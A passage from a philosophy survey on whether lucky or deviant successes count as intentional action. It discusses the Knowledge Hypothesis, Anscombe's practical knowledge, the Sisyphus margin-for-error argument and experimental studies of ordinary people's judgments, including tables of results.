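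This does not refute the Knowledge Hypothesis, which treats knowledge as only part of what explains intentional action. Pavese and colleagues themselves discuss a deviant case in which a philosopher intends to knock over his glass to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. He knows how to knock over a glass, but he does not do it intentionally. Something other than a lack of know-how must explain why, and the same may be true of the gunman.

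We can say that the gunman lacked the relevant knowledge only if we require knowledge about this particular shot. There is an independent reason to look at particular occasions. Carter and Shepherd imagine a hitter who is the best in the league against left-handed pitchers throwing fastballs and terrible against everyone else. He doesn't know how to hit baseballs in general, but he is in control when he gets a hit off a left-hander's fastball. So if control requires know-how, it must be know-how for the particular occasion.

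It is hard to say what the gunman would have to know about his shot. If he had to know that it would kill the man, he would fail, but so would the baseball player who connects once in twenty swings. Both would pass if they only had to know that success was sufficiently likely.

Perhaps he must know about the means by which he actually succeeds. Susie did not know that tapping on the box was a way to annoy Joe, and the gunman did not know that startling pigs was a way to kill his victim. But a bomber whose remote control works normally can set off the bomb intentionally even if he has no idea how pressing the button does it. If we reply that his means was pressing the button, which he knew about, then the gunman's means was firing the rifle, and he knew about that too. To separate the two cases, we would have to describe the means in enough detail to include the pigs but not the electronics.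 Gibbons objected to the appeal to plans because events are always more detailed than plans, and a similar objection applies here, since events are also more detailed than what the agent knows.

A principle that Pavese suggests for deviant cases faces the same difficulty. On this principle, a complex action is intentional only if we can break it down into a series of intentional actions that produce it. This excludes the case of Chisholm's nephew, who did not drive wildly on purpose. But the gunman did pull the trigger and fire the rifle on purpose, and this led to the death. To exclude his case too, we would have to count startling the pigs as a necessary part of the series. We would then need a reason not to count puncturing the lung in Robinson's example, since the shooter did not do that on purpose either.

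A more promising suggestion is that the gunman had the right knowledge but did not *exercise* it in killing the man. He exercised his marksmanship in aiming and firing, but the stampede did not depend on it. This seems true, but it may not explain much. Carter and Shepherd raise the problem for a theory on which you control an action if you know that you are performing it, and know this through exercising your knowledge of how to perform it. Exercising such knowledge seems to involve carrying out an intention, which requires more than the intention causing the intended result, because it could do so deviantly. So we have to add that the intention causes the result in the right way, which is what we wanted to explain. They consider whether Sosa's idea of a success that manifests competence could explain what the right way is, but then the explanation would rely on competence instead of knowledge.

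Carter and Shepherd think that control explains know-how, not the other way round. They imagine a climber, Jim, who has heard of three routes up a climbing wall and believes he can manage them all. Two require moves he could rarely pull off. He knows how to climb the wall only by the third route, and the natural explanation is that he has enough control only on that route.

A small change to the gunman's rifle suggests that his problem is not missing knowledge either. If there had been no gust, but the rifle's sight had been so badly bent that no carefully aimed shot could hit, the gunman would have been like Bobby with the faulty transmitter. Even before he fired, he would not have known that aiming and firing this rifle was a way to kill the man, and the knowledge account could identify this as the fault. With the good rifle and the gust, he did know it. He lacked only the knowledge that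 this particular shot would kill, and he lacked that because the bullet missed and the pigs did the killing. These same facts made the death look like a fluke, so citing the missing knowledge restates the problem instead of explaining it. The killing seems equally unintentional with either rifle, which suggests that the problem is the route from the shot to the death, which both versions share, rather than a gap in what he knew.

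## Must the agent know what he is doing?

Someone can know how to get what he wants without knowing, as he acts, whether he is getting it. Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing while they do it.

### Anscombe's practical knowledge

If we ask a man why he is sawing a plank and he answers that he didn't know he was sawing one, we will doubt that he is doing it intentionally. Normally he would know without having to watch his arm. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe called this practical knowledge, the knowledge an agent has, in acting, of what she is doing, without observing herself.

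Anscombe described an agent's knowledge of her own action with a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands". Someone who watches a house going up knows about it because it is there. Anscombe imagines a director who puts up a building purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting reports. If the workers do as he tells them, he knows what they are building, and they are building it because he has it in mind. An agent is related to her own action in roughly the same way.

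In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock formulates the thesis as the claim that, necessarily, if an agent is doing something intentionally, she knows that she is doing it intentionally. The action must be described the same way in both clauses. So if the gunman is intentionally killing the man, he must know that he is killing him, but he need not know that he is startling the pigs, because he doesn't startle them intentionally.

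When the pigs charge, the gunman seems not to know that he is killing the man, or to know it only as a bystander would. If he hasn't noticed that he missed, he correctly believes that he is killing the man, but he believes it because he thinks his bullet hit, and it is true because of pigs he hasn't seen. If he sees everything, he knows that his shot is bringing about the man's death, but only by observation. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, notes that for Anscombe, "I knew I was doing that, but only because I observed it" is a way of denying that one acted intentionally.

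So the thesis gives the expected verdict, and we don't have to decide how finely to describe the gunman's means. It also fits the version where he notices the pigs and drives them towards his victim, because there he knows, in Anscombe's sense, what he is doing with the pigs.

### The carbon copier

Davidson thought an agent can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. His example is a man who writes heavily on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, trying to make ten legible copies at once. The man does not know whether he is succeeding and has no confidence that he is. But Davidson held that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly making them intentionally.

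Davidson kept a weaker requirement, that an agent must know what he is doing under *some* description. The copier meets it because he knows he is writing. The gunman also meets it because he knows he is firing a gun. The requirement therefore can't explain why the killing was not intentional.

Michael Thompson and Will Small defend the original thesis by pointing out that it concerns actions in progress. A woman can be driving to your house even if a crash stops her from arriving. On Small's view, she is driving there as long as her arrival would be no accident and only an accident would stop her. If she is driving there intentionally, her arrival would be no accident because she is carrying out a plan she knows how to carry out. Her belief that she is driving to your house is then true, and not by luck, so it looks like knowledge.

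Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, separates two versions of Davidson's story to explain this reply. In the ordinary version, the man checks the bottom sheet after writing, and if the copy is too faint, he makes the missing ones on a second pass. He is making ten copies the whole time and knows it, even if his first pass fails. In the desperate version, he gets only one try. Thompson and Small accept that the desperate copier doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins.

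Kirley thinks this comparison confuses flukes with surprises. If you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up, you will win five times out of six. Winning is no surprise, but it is still luck. A dancer with stage fright may expect to botch a difficult move she has mastered in practice. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but she will have done it intentionally. The difference is that she knows how to do the move, whereas nobody knows how to win the dice game. Kirley considers the desperate copier to be like the dancer, since he is using an ability he could use again.

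Kirley argues that Thompson and Small go wrong by tacitly assuming that people who know how to do something also know *that* they know how. Michelle hasn't practised for a long time and wonders whether she can still play the *Moonlight Sonata*. She sits down and plays it through. Her know-how explains why she hits the right notes. If she had known beforehand that she could still play it, that might have explained why she felt confident or agreed to give a recital, but not why she played well. The desperate copier lacks the same sort of knowledge as Michelle, and Kirley concludes that intentional action can't require it, because it doesn't explain success even in people who have it.

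Whether the copier is like Michelle depends on details that Davidson left out. If his writing reaches the tenth sheet only when the paper happens to be unusually thin, the lottery comparison seems fair. But Thompson and Small need every desperate copier to be like the lottery winner, including one whose writing regularly reaches the tenth sheet and who merely doubts that it will.

### Sisyphus mops the floor

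Thompson and Small can reply that the desperate copier is an odd case and that a good theory may justify rejecting our intuitions about it. Piñeros Glasscock therefore argues against the thesis from a general principle about knowledge.

In Greek myth, Sisyphus must push a rock up a hill for ever. In Piñeros Glasscock's story, Hades gives him a mop instead and tells him to clean the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. At noon the water is as clean as a spring, but it gets gradually dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus mops skilfully and attentively throughout. At noon he is sure that he is cleaning the floors, then he slowly loses confidence, and at midnight he is sure that he is making them dirtier. Now divide the day into milliseconds:

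1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. Whenever he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he knows that he is.
3. Whenever he knows that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he is still doing so a millisecond later.
4. So he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight.

The conclusion is false, so one of the premises must be false. Premise 2 is Anscombe's thesis. Premise 3 applies a "margin for error" principle that Williamson used to argue that people cannot always know even whether they feel cold. Sisyphus can't tell one millisecond from the next, so if his belief were about to become false, it would be true now only by luck and would not be knowledge.

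A defender of Anscombe could reject premise 3 by arguing that practical knowledge causes what it is about. On this view, Sisyphus doesn't have to detect when he stops cleaning, because he determines it himself by ceasing to intend to clean. Piñeros Glasscock answers that Sisyphus's intention doesn't determine how dirty the water is. Anscombe's director faces a similar limit if his electrician carries out every order perfectly but all his other workers are disobedient or incompetent. The director correctly believes that the electrician is doing as he ordered, but he forms such beliefs about all the workers and is usually wrong, so Piñeros Glasscock denies that he has knowledge. This resembles the case of the driver who looks at the one real barn among fakes, and anyone who thinks that the driver has knowledge may say the same of the director.

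Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, accept the argument against the thesis as stated but defend a weaker thesis. On this version, someone who does a thing intentionally must know that she is doing it, and must know this through her knowledge of how to do it. She need not know that she is doing it *intentionally*. If Sisyphus knows that he is cleaning, the margin for error principle now implies only that he is still cleaning a millisecond later. It doesn't follow that he is still cleaning intentionally, so we can't continue the argument by applying the weaker thesis again.

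Beddor and Pavese accept an odd result of this view. There is a last moment at which Sisyphus cleans the floors intentionally. Just afterwards he is still cleaning them, but no longer intentionally, because he no longer knows that he is. Yet he mops with the same skill and for the same purpose as before. Any sharp boundary will look arbitrary when we divide time this finely, but it is strange that this one depends on what he can know about the water and not on how he mops.

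The weaker thesis also conflicts with Anscombe's view that some things, such as greeting someone, can only be done intentionally. Beddor and Pavese imagine Diogenes greeting arrivals in the Underworld, one a minute, from nine in the morning. He greets the first one heartily, but he gradually tires and ignores the last one at midnight. If every greeting is intentional, we can infer that he is greeting people intentionally from the fact that he is still greeting them, and the earlier argument applies again.

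They therefore deny that greetings must be intentional. Their example is Glen, whose taxi driver tells him, as a prank, that the local greeting is a wave with the left hand. The real greeting is a wave with the right hand, and a left-handed wave is an insult. Glen means to greet an acquaintance with his left hand but mixes up his hands and waves with his right, and the acquaintance waves back. Glen meant to greet him and did, but by accident.

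This works for greeting, but some philosophers argue that "cleaning the floors intentionally" is itself something one can only do intentionally. If so, the weaker thesis implies that Sisyphus knows he is cleaning the floors intentionally, which brings back premise 2.

### A batter who usually fails

Sisyphus loses control of the result as the water gets dirtier, so we might doubt that he is still cleaning intentionally in the borderline moments. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, prefer an example in which the agent's control is not in doubt. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got 212 base hits (balls struck so that the batter safely reaches first base), with a batting average of .359 against a league average of .263. Suppose that Pujols swings with perfect control, believes as he swings that he is getting a hit, and gets one. He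 seems to get the hit intentionally, but he doesn't seem to know that he is getting it, since he fails on nearly two-thirds of his attempts.

Shepherd and Carter conclude that intentional action tolerates a greater risk of failure than knowledge does. They find the same pattern in everyday cases, such as a cook who tries to crack eggs without spilling yolk down the side of the bowl and often fails.

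Small allows that a golfer can hole a putt through skill even though she might have missed. But he also requires that any failure be "some accident", and most of Pujols's outs are not accidents. Kirley suggests that a batter's hits may not be fully intentional, because the right way to swing depends on what the opponents do, which the batter can't know in advance. That may be true of baseball, but the cook has no opponents. Kirley grants that an agent can carry out her means intelligently without knowing that she will succeed.

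Another reply, proposed by Pavese, is that Pujols only has to know that he is sufficiently likely to get a hit. Shepherd and Carter answer with the example of Ticha, a good basketball player who underrates herself. She thinks a shot has a 25 per cent chance of going in when the chance is 50 per cent, and she makes it. She seems to make it intentionally, although her belief about her chances is false.

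Beddor and Pavese suggest that the agent might only have to know that she is doing something that is a possible means to her end. Carter and Shepherd object, in their separate paper on control, that the means can be chancy too. The footballer Megan Rapinoe might try to score by putting a certain spin on the ball, but manage the spin only 65 per cent of the time, so she might not know she is doing it. It's more plausible that she at least knows she is kicking the ball. But if knowing that is enough, the requirement no longer excludes the gunman, who knew that he was firing a gun and that firing a gun is a possible means of killing.

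Some philosophers give up the claim that intentional action *always* involves practical knowledge. John Schwenkler thinks that it does in paradigm cases and that exceptions need a special explanation. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that the will's function may be to produce practical knowledge, as the heart's is to pump blood, and a function can go unfulfilled. Beddor and Pavese object that such views make no prediction about abnormal cases. The gunman's case is abnormal, so on these views his lack of practical knowledge does not settle whether he killed the man intentionally.

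### Intention as the form of an action

Some of Anscombe's followers think that her account avoids deviant causal chains altogether. Paul explains their view using the distinction between efficient and formal causes. An efficient cause sets something going, while a formal cause makes it the kind of thing it is. For example, an arm going up might be a signal for an assassination to begin, but the same movement could have been a stretch or a vote. On the formal-cause view, it is a signal because the agent understands it as one, and her practical knowledge unites a series of movements into a single action with a purpose.

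The causal theory treats the intention and the movement as separate things, so it leaves room for freak connections between them. The formal view is supposed to leave no such room. The philosopher whose hand shakes and knocks over his glass did not think of the shaking as a step in distracting his commentator, so the spasm and the falling glass did not have the form of an action.

David Horst develops a related idea in "Actions and Accidents" (2015). When someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that she is doing what she intends, and Horst argues that the causal theory is ill-equipped to explain this. He proposes that an intention is a special kind of cause that by its nature represents its effect. What the agent has in mind is then part of how the intention causes its effect, and not just a description that the result might happen to fit.

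Paul adapts an example from Anscombe to argue that the formal view has its own deviance problem. Two gardeners are pumping water they know is poisoned into the tank that supplies a house. One wants to kill the people in the house. The other doesn't care about them and only wants his pay. Both know, without observing themselves, that they are poisoning the people in the house. If this knowledge gives an action its form, both gardeners are performing an intentional poisoning. But the second gardener seems to foresee the poisoning as a side effect without intending it.

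The natural reply is that the second gardener did not reason from the poisoning to a decision to pump. Paul answers that the gardener took the poison into account and decided to go ahead anyway, so leaving it out of his reasoning already assumes the distinction between aims and side effects. Paul solves the problem by treating an intention as a commitment to bring something about, not as a kind of knowledge. If the people in the house switched to bottled water, only the first gardener would look for another way to poison them.

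The gardeners' case raises a different problem from the gunman's. On the formal view, too much counts as intended in the gardeners' case, but nothing in it happens by luck. Paul's solution doesn't help with the gunman's case, since the gunman was fully committed to the man's death and would presumably have fired again.

It's also doubtful that the formal view handles the gunman as easily as it handles the shaking hand. The gunman did act, he thought of his shot as a way of killing the man, and the man died because he fired it. Someone who holds Horst's view could say that the gunman didn't represent death by stampede. But Robinson's shooter didn't represent death by drowning either, and he killed intentionally. A passage in *Intention* poses a further problem for the view. Anscombe writes that if someone does one thing intending to bring about another, and correctly thinks that the first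 will lead to the second, then they bring about the second intentionally. The gunman correctly thought that the man would die if he fired, so the passage, read literally, makes the killing intentional.

### Which comes first, the accident or the ignorance?

Beddor and Pavese think that missing knowledge explains why some successes are not under the agent's control. In one of their examples, Artemis shoots at a papier-mâché statue that she mistakes for a deer. The arrow goes through the statue and hits a real deer behind it. She has a justified true belief that she is shooting a deer, but she doesn't know it, and she doesn't shoot the deer intentionally.

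Carter and Shepherd change the story so that Artemis picks out one of ten real deer and hits it with a skilful shot. Unknown to her, invisible force fields protect the other nine. On the view that a belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been false, she doesn't know that she is shooting a deer, because she could easily have aimed at a protected one. But she seems to be in full control of the shot. If so, the arrow's odd route through the statue, and not simply her lack of knowledge, spoiled the first shot. Pujols's case supports the same conclusion without force fields, since he lacks the knowledge but his hit is still no accident.

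Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, proposes a less demanding kind of knowledge. To turn a bicycle right, you normally begin by steering left. Billy, a competent cyclist, sincerely says that you begin by steering right, but when he turns right he steers left first. Kearl holds that Billy has "ability-constituting knowledge", which guides what he does even though he can't state it, and that reasons cause an action in the right way only if the agent manifests such knowledge. This may explain why Billy's turn is intentional when a beginner's lucky bullseye at darts is not. But it faces the same problem as the appeal to exercising know-how, because a good marksman uses such knowledge in aiming even when the pigs kill the victim.

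Thompson and Small would say that practical knowledge makes a success no accident. This is plausible for the copier who checks his work, because he keeps track of what he is doing and corrects it until he has ten copies. The gunman can't correct anything once he has fired. And if he is a good marksman, on Small's account of action in progress he *is* killing the man as he pulls the trigger, since the man will die unless something interferes. He also seems to know that he is killing him. A gust of wind then interferes, but the pigs cause the man's death anyway. Thompson and Small could reply that the killing the gunman knew about ended when the bullet missed, and that the stampede was no part of it. But they would then need to explain why it wasn't, and what he knew as he fired doesn't explain this.

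If a second marksman fires in exactly the same way as the gunman and his bullet hits, the two men have the same skill, plan and thoughts until the gust. Our only ground for saying that the second man knew he was killing his victim and the gunman didn't is what happened to the bullets after both had finished acting. The gunman lacks practical knowledge of the killing because the death was accidental, so his lack of knowledge can't have made it accidental.

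## Do people judge lucky successes to be unintentional?

The arguments so far rest on philosophers' judgments about cases, and philosophers disagree about several of these cases. Someone who has defended a theory for years may also judge cases in ways that favor it. Researchers have therefore asked people with no theory to defend about similar stories. Their answers can't settle what intentional action is, but they can show whether ordinary people share the philosophers' intuitions and what might produce those intuitions.

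### Beginner's luck

Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe reported in 1997 that people tend not to count beginner's luck as intentional. In a 2003 experiment, Knobe described Jake, who must hit the bull's-eye to win a rifle contest. In one version, Jake is an expert and his aim is perfect. In the other, he is a poor shot, his hand slips and the bullet goes wild, but it lands on the bull's-eye anyway. People were much less willing to say that the unskilled Jake hit the bull's-eye intentionally.

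Sousa and colleagues asked people to justify their answers to similar stories. Most of those who called the hit unintentional said that it hadn't happened in the way Jake meant it to, and did not mention how good a shot he was. Jake's lack of skill may therefore not be why people judge the hit unintentional.

### Alvin's email

Pavese and colleagues tested stories in which someone acts on a belief that is true only by luck. In their first study, each of 478 Americans read one of three stories, in either a lucky or a control version. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever has won a promotion. A trustworthy friend tells him that Ed got it, and Alvin thinks he remembers Ed's email address. He writes to "Our New Supervisor" at that address. But Susan got the promotion, and the address is hers, so the message reaches the new supervisor. In the control version, Alvin correctly believes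 from the start that Susan got the promotion and that the address is hers.

People then rated three statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree): that Alvin knew the new supervisor had that address, that he knew how to email the new supervisor, and that he did so intentionally.

The later studies used different stories with the same kinds of question:

- **The lottery.** Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose a company lottery in which the prize is a cruise. He picks a number between one and a million, and loses. In the control version he knows that the boss has rigged the draw and which number will win, so he picks another.
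- **The desert guide.** Mary is leading lost travellers through a desert. She sees what looks like water to the north and takes them there. It was a mirage, but there happens to be a hidden pool at the spot. In the control version she really saw water.
- **The stopped clock.** Silvia, a wartime spy, must send a radio signal at exactly 4 p.m. Her clock stopped at 4 p.m. the day before, and she happens to look at it at 4 p.m. In the control version the clock works.

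The table gives average agreement in the control version, followed by the lucky version.

| Story | People | Knows the relevant fact | Knows how | Acts intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 33.41 / −13.64 | 39.96 / 3.78 | 43.06 / −9.82 |
| Lottery | 157 | 42.12 / 15.38 | 38.97 / −6.70 | 43.65 / 2.14 |
| Desert guide | 159 | 9.27 / −26.32 | 18.11 / −19.43 | 28.30 / −10.78 |
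| Stopped clock | 157 | 39.51 / −12.15 | 44.39 / 40.34 | 44.24 / 13.88 |
| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 41.13 / −12.84 | 46.49 / 31.27 | 46.40 / 11.51 |

Luck lowered agreement that the act was intentional by 30 to 53 points in every study, but the average answer moved from agreement to disagreement only in the first study and the desert study. In the lottery study, the average was almost neutral, and people still leaned towards saying that Silvia intentionally sent the signal at 4 p.m. An average near the middle can also result from people disagreeing sharply with each other. In the reworded clock study, the standard deviation of answers about the lucky case was 40 points on a 100-point scale, so many people must have answered near one end or the other.

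The wording may have contributed to the drop. The lucky versions of the lottery, desert and clock stories describe the success as "pure luck" or "incredible luck", which comes close to suggesting an answer. The lottery story calls it pure luck that Alvin lost, although his chance of losing was 999,999 in a million.

In the original clock study, the stopped clock made no clear difference to whether people thought Silvia knew how to send the signal on time, but it cut agreement that she did so intentionally by 30 points. Pavese and colleagues suspected that people had taken the know-how question to be about what Silvia can usually do. They ran the study again, asking whether she knew how to do it "on Tuesday" and "using her device". This time the stopped clock made a difference of 15 points to the know-how rating, but it lowered the rating for acting intentionally by 35.

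### Does missing knowledge explain the drop?

Pavese and colleagues wanted to show that people deny the action was intentional *because* they deny the knowledge. Part of their evidence is a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. If luck lowered ratings of intention only by lowering ratings of knowledge and know-how, people who gave the same ratings for knowledge and know-how should give similar ratings for intention, whichever version they read. Any remaining difference between the versions is called the direct effect.

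In the first study, the path from luck through knowledge and then know-how accounted for about 11 of the 53 points, and a direct effect of about 40 remained. The direct effect was about 11 of 42 points in the lottery study, 16 of 39 in the desert study and 25 of 35 in the reworded clock study. So judgments about knowledge left much of the drop unexplained, especially in the email and clock stories.

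Mediation analysis can't show that judgments about knowledge *caused* even the rest of the drop. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the story, but they couldn't randomly assign people's views about what Alvin knew. People might have decided first that the email got through by a fluke, and then marked Alvin down on every question. Or they might have denied that he knew how to email the supervisor because they had already decided that he didn't do it intentionally. Either could produce the same correlations. Pavese and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the email study with the questions in random order. This makes it less likely that question order produced the result, but it doesn't rule out either explanation.

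The lottery study has the same weakness as Gibbons's stories about Cindy, because the two versions differ in more than what Alvin knows. In the rigged lottery he could have picked the winning number and chose not to, whereas in the fair one he would almost certainly have lost whatever he picked. People also leaned towards saying that he *knew* he would lose the fair lottery, so it is hard to explain their answers about intention by saying that he didn't know the outcome.

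Pavese and colleagues also discuss a 2019 experiment by Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd, in which Charlie picks a manual on changing light bulbs that happens to be the only accurate one on a shelf of fakes. People tended to agree that he knew how to change a bulb. But they also tended to agree that he knew that the manual's method was a way to change one, so the result doesn't show that they separate know-how from knowledge of means. The experiment did not ask whether he changed the bulb intentionally.

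### Are the stories just deviant?

Perhaps people judged that Alvin didn't intentionally email the supervisor because the message reached her by an odd route. In that case the experiments would only confirm that deviance matters. Pavese and colleagues answer that in a deviant case, something disturbs the chain of events after the agent starts to act, so the outcome doesn't come about by the means he intended. Nothing disturbed Alvin's email. They add that deviance doesn't usually take away know-how, as in their example of the philosopher and his glass, whereas the lucky stories mostly lowered ratings of know-how too.

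This answer works well for Mary, who walked north as she planned and found water where she expected it. It is less convincing for Alvin, who thought he was writing to Ed, but Susan got the message. People may have denied that he emailed the new supervisor intentionally because they thought he meant to email someone else.

Whether Silvia carried out her plan depends on what we count as her plan. Her clock broke on Monday, and on Tuesday she sent the signal just when it read 4 p.m. But we could say she planned to go by a *working* clock, and so did not carry out her plan. Pavese and colleagues call this reply ad hoc, because an action can be intentional without matching the agent's intentions perfectly. Someone can intentionally insult a person with a string of obscenities even if the person misses a few of them. That is true, but the missed obscenities are a small departure from the plan,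 like the punctured lung in Robinson's example, and relying on a stopped clock seems a bigger one.

If the stories really contain no deviance, we can learn little from them about the gunman. Alvin, Mary and Silvia are lucky that their beliefs are true, and nothing then interferes with their actions, whereas the good marksman's luck comes after he has fired.

### Because she wanted it

Quillien and German (2021) propose a different theory in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*. They argue that people consider an outcome intentional to the extent that it causally depended on how much the agent wanted it. In *Luck and intentional action* (2026), Quillien uses this theory to explain why luck affects judgments of intentionality.

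The explanation relies on people treating some causes as stronger than others. A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people name the lightning as the cause. Quillien suggests that people consider whether the outcome would have happened without the cause, and whether the cause would still have produced it if the background had been slightly different. The gunman's desire does well on the first test because the man would have lived without it, but it does poorly on the second because the same desire and shot would have left him alive if no pigs had been nearby.

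Quillien first gave Knobe's stories about Jake to 198 people, who answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Some stories were about the bull's-eye, and others were about Jake shooting his aunt. Across both kinds of story, the average rating for intention was 6.65 when Jake was skilled and 5.19 when he was not. Ratings for whether the outcome happened *because he wanted it to* were similar, at 6.56 and 5.35.

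Another experiment comes closer to the gunman's case. Liz wants a green gumball from a machine with two containers, one mostly green and one mostly purple. She presses the button for the mostly green container, either knowing what the buttons do or choosing one at random. In some versions the machine works normally, while in others it mixes up the containers and draws from the mostly purple one, but a green gumball comes out anyway. The version in which Liz knows what the buttons do and the machine mixes up the containers fits Zagzebski's recipe, since bad luck spoils a sensible attempt and good luck then makes it succeed.

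Among 142 people, the average rating for intention was 4.65 when the machine worked and 3.14 when it mixed up the containers. The mix-up made more difference when Liz knew what the buttons did. Judgments about whether she got a green gumball because she wanted one followed the same pattern. The mix-up had no clear effect on judgments about whether she knew how to get one, so ratings of intention fell without a matching fall in ratings of know-how. This doesn't contradict the Knowledge Hypothesis, which is only the claim that knowledge is *part* of the explanation. But Quillien had predicted the pattern from the causal account, and the know-how account yields no prediction about it.

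The two accounts also differ over a puzzle about means and ends. Joan pulls a lever that fires an arrow down one of ten paths at random, hoping to kill Bill, who is on path eight. The arrow goes down path eight and kills him. Sally presses a button on a game show, hoping the machine will pick one of its few green balls, because a green ball wins a car. The machine picks a green ball. Quillien asked 673 people about either the means, such as getting the green ball, or the end, such as winning the car.

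| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Intentional | Happened because she wanted it | Knows how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan sends the arrow down path eight | 2.62 | 2.68 | 2.13 |
| Joan kills Bill | 6.01 | 5.39 | 5.01 |
| Sally gets a green ball | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.88 |
| Sally wins the car | 2.70 | 2.22 | 4.36 |

For Joan, all three ratings are much higher for the end than for the means. Sally's results favour the know-how account in one respect, because people thought she won the car slightly more intentionally than she got the ball, and only the know-how ratings show a similar difference. But people rated Joan's killing of Bill as far more intentional than Sally's winning of the car, while they rated Joan's know-how about killing Bill only a little above Sally's know-how about winning the car. The causal ratings match the gap in intentionality much better.

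In an experiment by Pavese and Henne, which Quillien discusses, a game show contestant hopes to open door three and thinks that a button will open one of ten doors at random, but the button is rigged to always open door three. People denied that the contestant opened it intentionally. The know-how account explains this easily. The causal account seems to have more trouble, because the button was perfectly reliable. Quillien suggests that people imagine how the game would have gone without the rigging. A simpler answer is that the contestant would have pressed the button and opened door three whichever door he had been hoping for, so in that sense his wanting door three didn't cause it to open.

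Across all twelve conditions in the three experiments, average ratings for intention correlated at .98 with ratings for causation and .82 with ratings for know-how. The correlation with causation is less impressive if people treat "she got it because she wanted it" as another way of saying she got it intentionally. Quillien answers that in earlier experiments the two judgments differed where the theory predicted they would. Still, people may judge that the desire was a strong cause because they already think the action was intentional. Quillien also used mediation analysis, which attributed about half of the mix-up's effect to judgments of causation, but acknowledges that this method rarely reveals which judgment causes which.

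### When the shooter is a murderer

The gunman is trying to commit murder, and this may affect how people describe what he did. In Knobe's other version of the Jake story, Jake shoots at his aunt to inherit her money. His hand slips, but the bullet hits her in the heart. His lack of skill made much less difference in this version, and people said he killed her intentionally. Quillien found the same pattern, but notes that people may also think it is easier to hit a person than a bull's-eye.

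The experiment by Sousa and colleagues varied the morality of the shooter's aim and the strangeness of the events that led from the shot to the vase. Each of 306 people read about a poor marksman who fires at a vase a hundred metres away and misses. In some versions he is Sam, who wants to break the vase to upset his neighbour, and in others he is Fred, who has to break it to win a game. In the least strange version, the bullet bounces off a rock and hits the vase. In a stranger one, it hits a passing car's tyre and sets off a chain of accidents with a branch, a log and a mousetrap, until a frightened squirrel knocks the vase over. In the strangest, a boy chasing the squirrel gets frustrated and throws the vase.

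| Did he break the vase intentionally? (0 to 6) | Rock | Squirrel | Boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, who wants to upset his neighbour | 5.71 | 4.67 | 2.80 |
| Fred, who wants to win a game | 4.30 | 2.90 | 1.93 |

The squirrel version is the most like the gunman's case, because a missed shot frightens an animal that then does the damage. Sam's average rating in that version is well above the midpoint of 3. Keil's claim that none of us would accept the gunman's killing as intentional therefore looks too strong, at least for non-philosophers. However, the experiment didn't test the pigs case itself, and Sam was a bad shot, whereas the closest match with a Gettier case involves a good marksman.

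Sousa and colleagues explain the results by saying that "intentionally" has two meanings. In the first, the agent only has to intend the outcome and bring it about. One person wrote of Sam, "He intended to break the vase and succeeded." In the second, the outcome must also come about as planned. Another person complained that Fred "didn't mean to break the vase with a ricochet". On this explanation, bad aims draw attention to what the agent intended, so people are more likely to use the first meaning.

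Rogers, Alicke and colleagues (2019), in *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, think instead that people adjust their judgments to justify blaming someone they dislike. They told 234 students about Melissa, who has never fired a gun. In a rage, she fires from her car without aiming and kills her husband. Students rated the killing 7.69 out of 10 for intention when the story said that she had abused him, and 6.31 when it said that he had abused her. The shot was the same in both versions, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how much they thought she wanted to kill him.

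Rogers and colleagues also report a mediation analysis. In their model, blaming Melissa more leads people to think she was more confident of hitting him, which leads them to see more intention. Blame thus comes before intention, as knowledge does in the model of Pavese and colleagues. Each team found support for the order it proposed, but neither result shows that people form their judgments in that order.

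Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom found in 2003 that people also blame an agent less for harm he intended and caused if it came about in a deviant way, and praise him less for a good outcome that came about like this. But deviance seems to reduce blame less than it reduces judgments of intention. In the vase experiment, blame for Sam fell from 5.87 out of 6 in the rock case to 4.73 in the boy case, while the rating for intention fell by almost 3 points.

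If the gunman's wickedness affects our judgment, then, it probably makes the killing seem *more* intentional. It can't easily explain why philosophers think the killing was not intentional, so their verdict may be more trustworthy than if the bias made the killing seem less intentional. Fred's case is a better guide to what people think when blame is not involved. The average answer in the squirrel version was almost exactly at the midpoint, and answers varied widely on both sides of it, so even without a murderer, people do not agree that a success like this is unintentional.

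## Is it enough that the success was reliable or safe?

A frightened squirrel hardly ever breaks a vase, and pigs hardly ever trample a man just after a bullet misses him. Perhaps this is why such successes seem like flukes. If so, we could set aside what the agent knew and ask how often his way of acting works, or how easily it could have failed on this occasion.

### Ann and the litmus paper

In 1994 the philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser made reliability part of a full analysis of intentional action. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, still finds it the most convincing analysis there is, and builds a simpler one from it. On Mele and Moser's analysis, someone does a thing intentionally if and only if she meets four conditions:

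1. She does it, and her doing it is an action.
2. In doing it, she follows a plan that is part of her intention.
3. Either it comes about in roughly the way her evidence made likely, or her success shows a reliable skill at doing it in the way she did.
4. Her route was a reliable means in her circumstances, and this reliability depended on her having reliable control over whether she succeeded.

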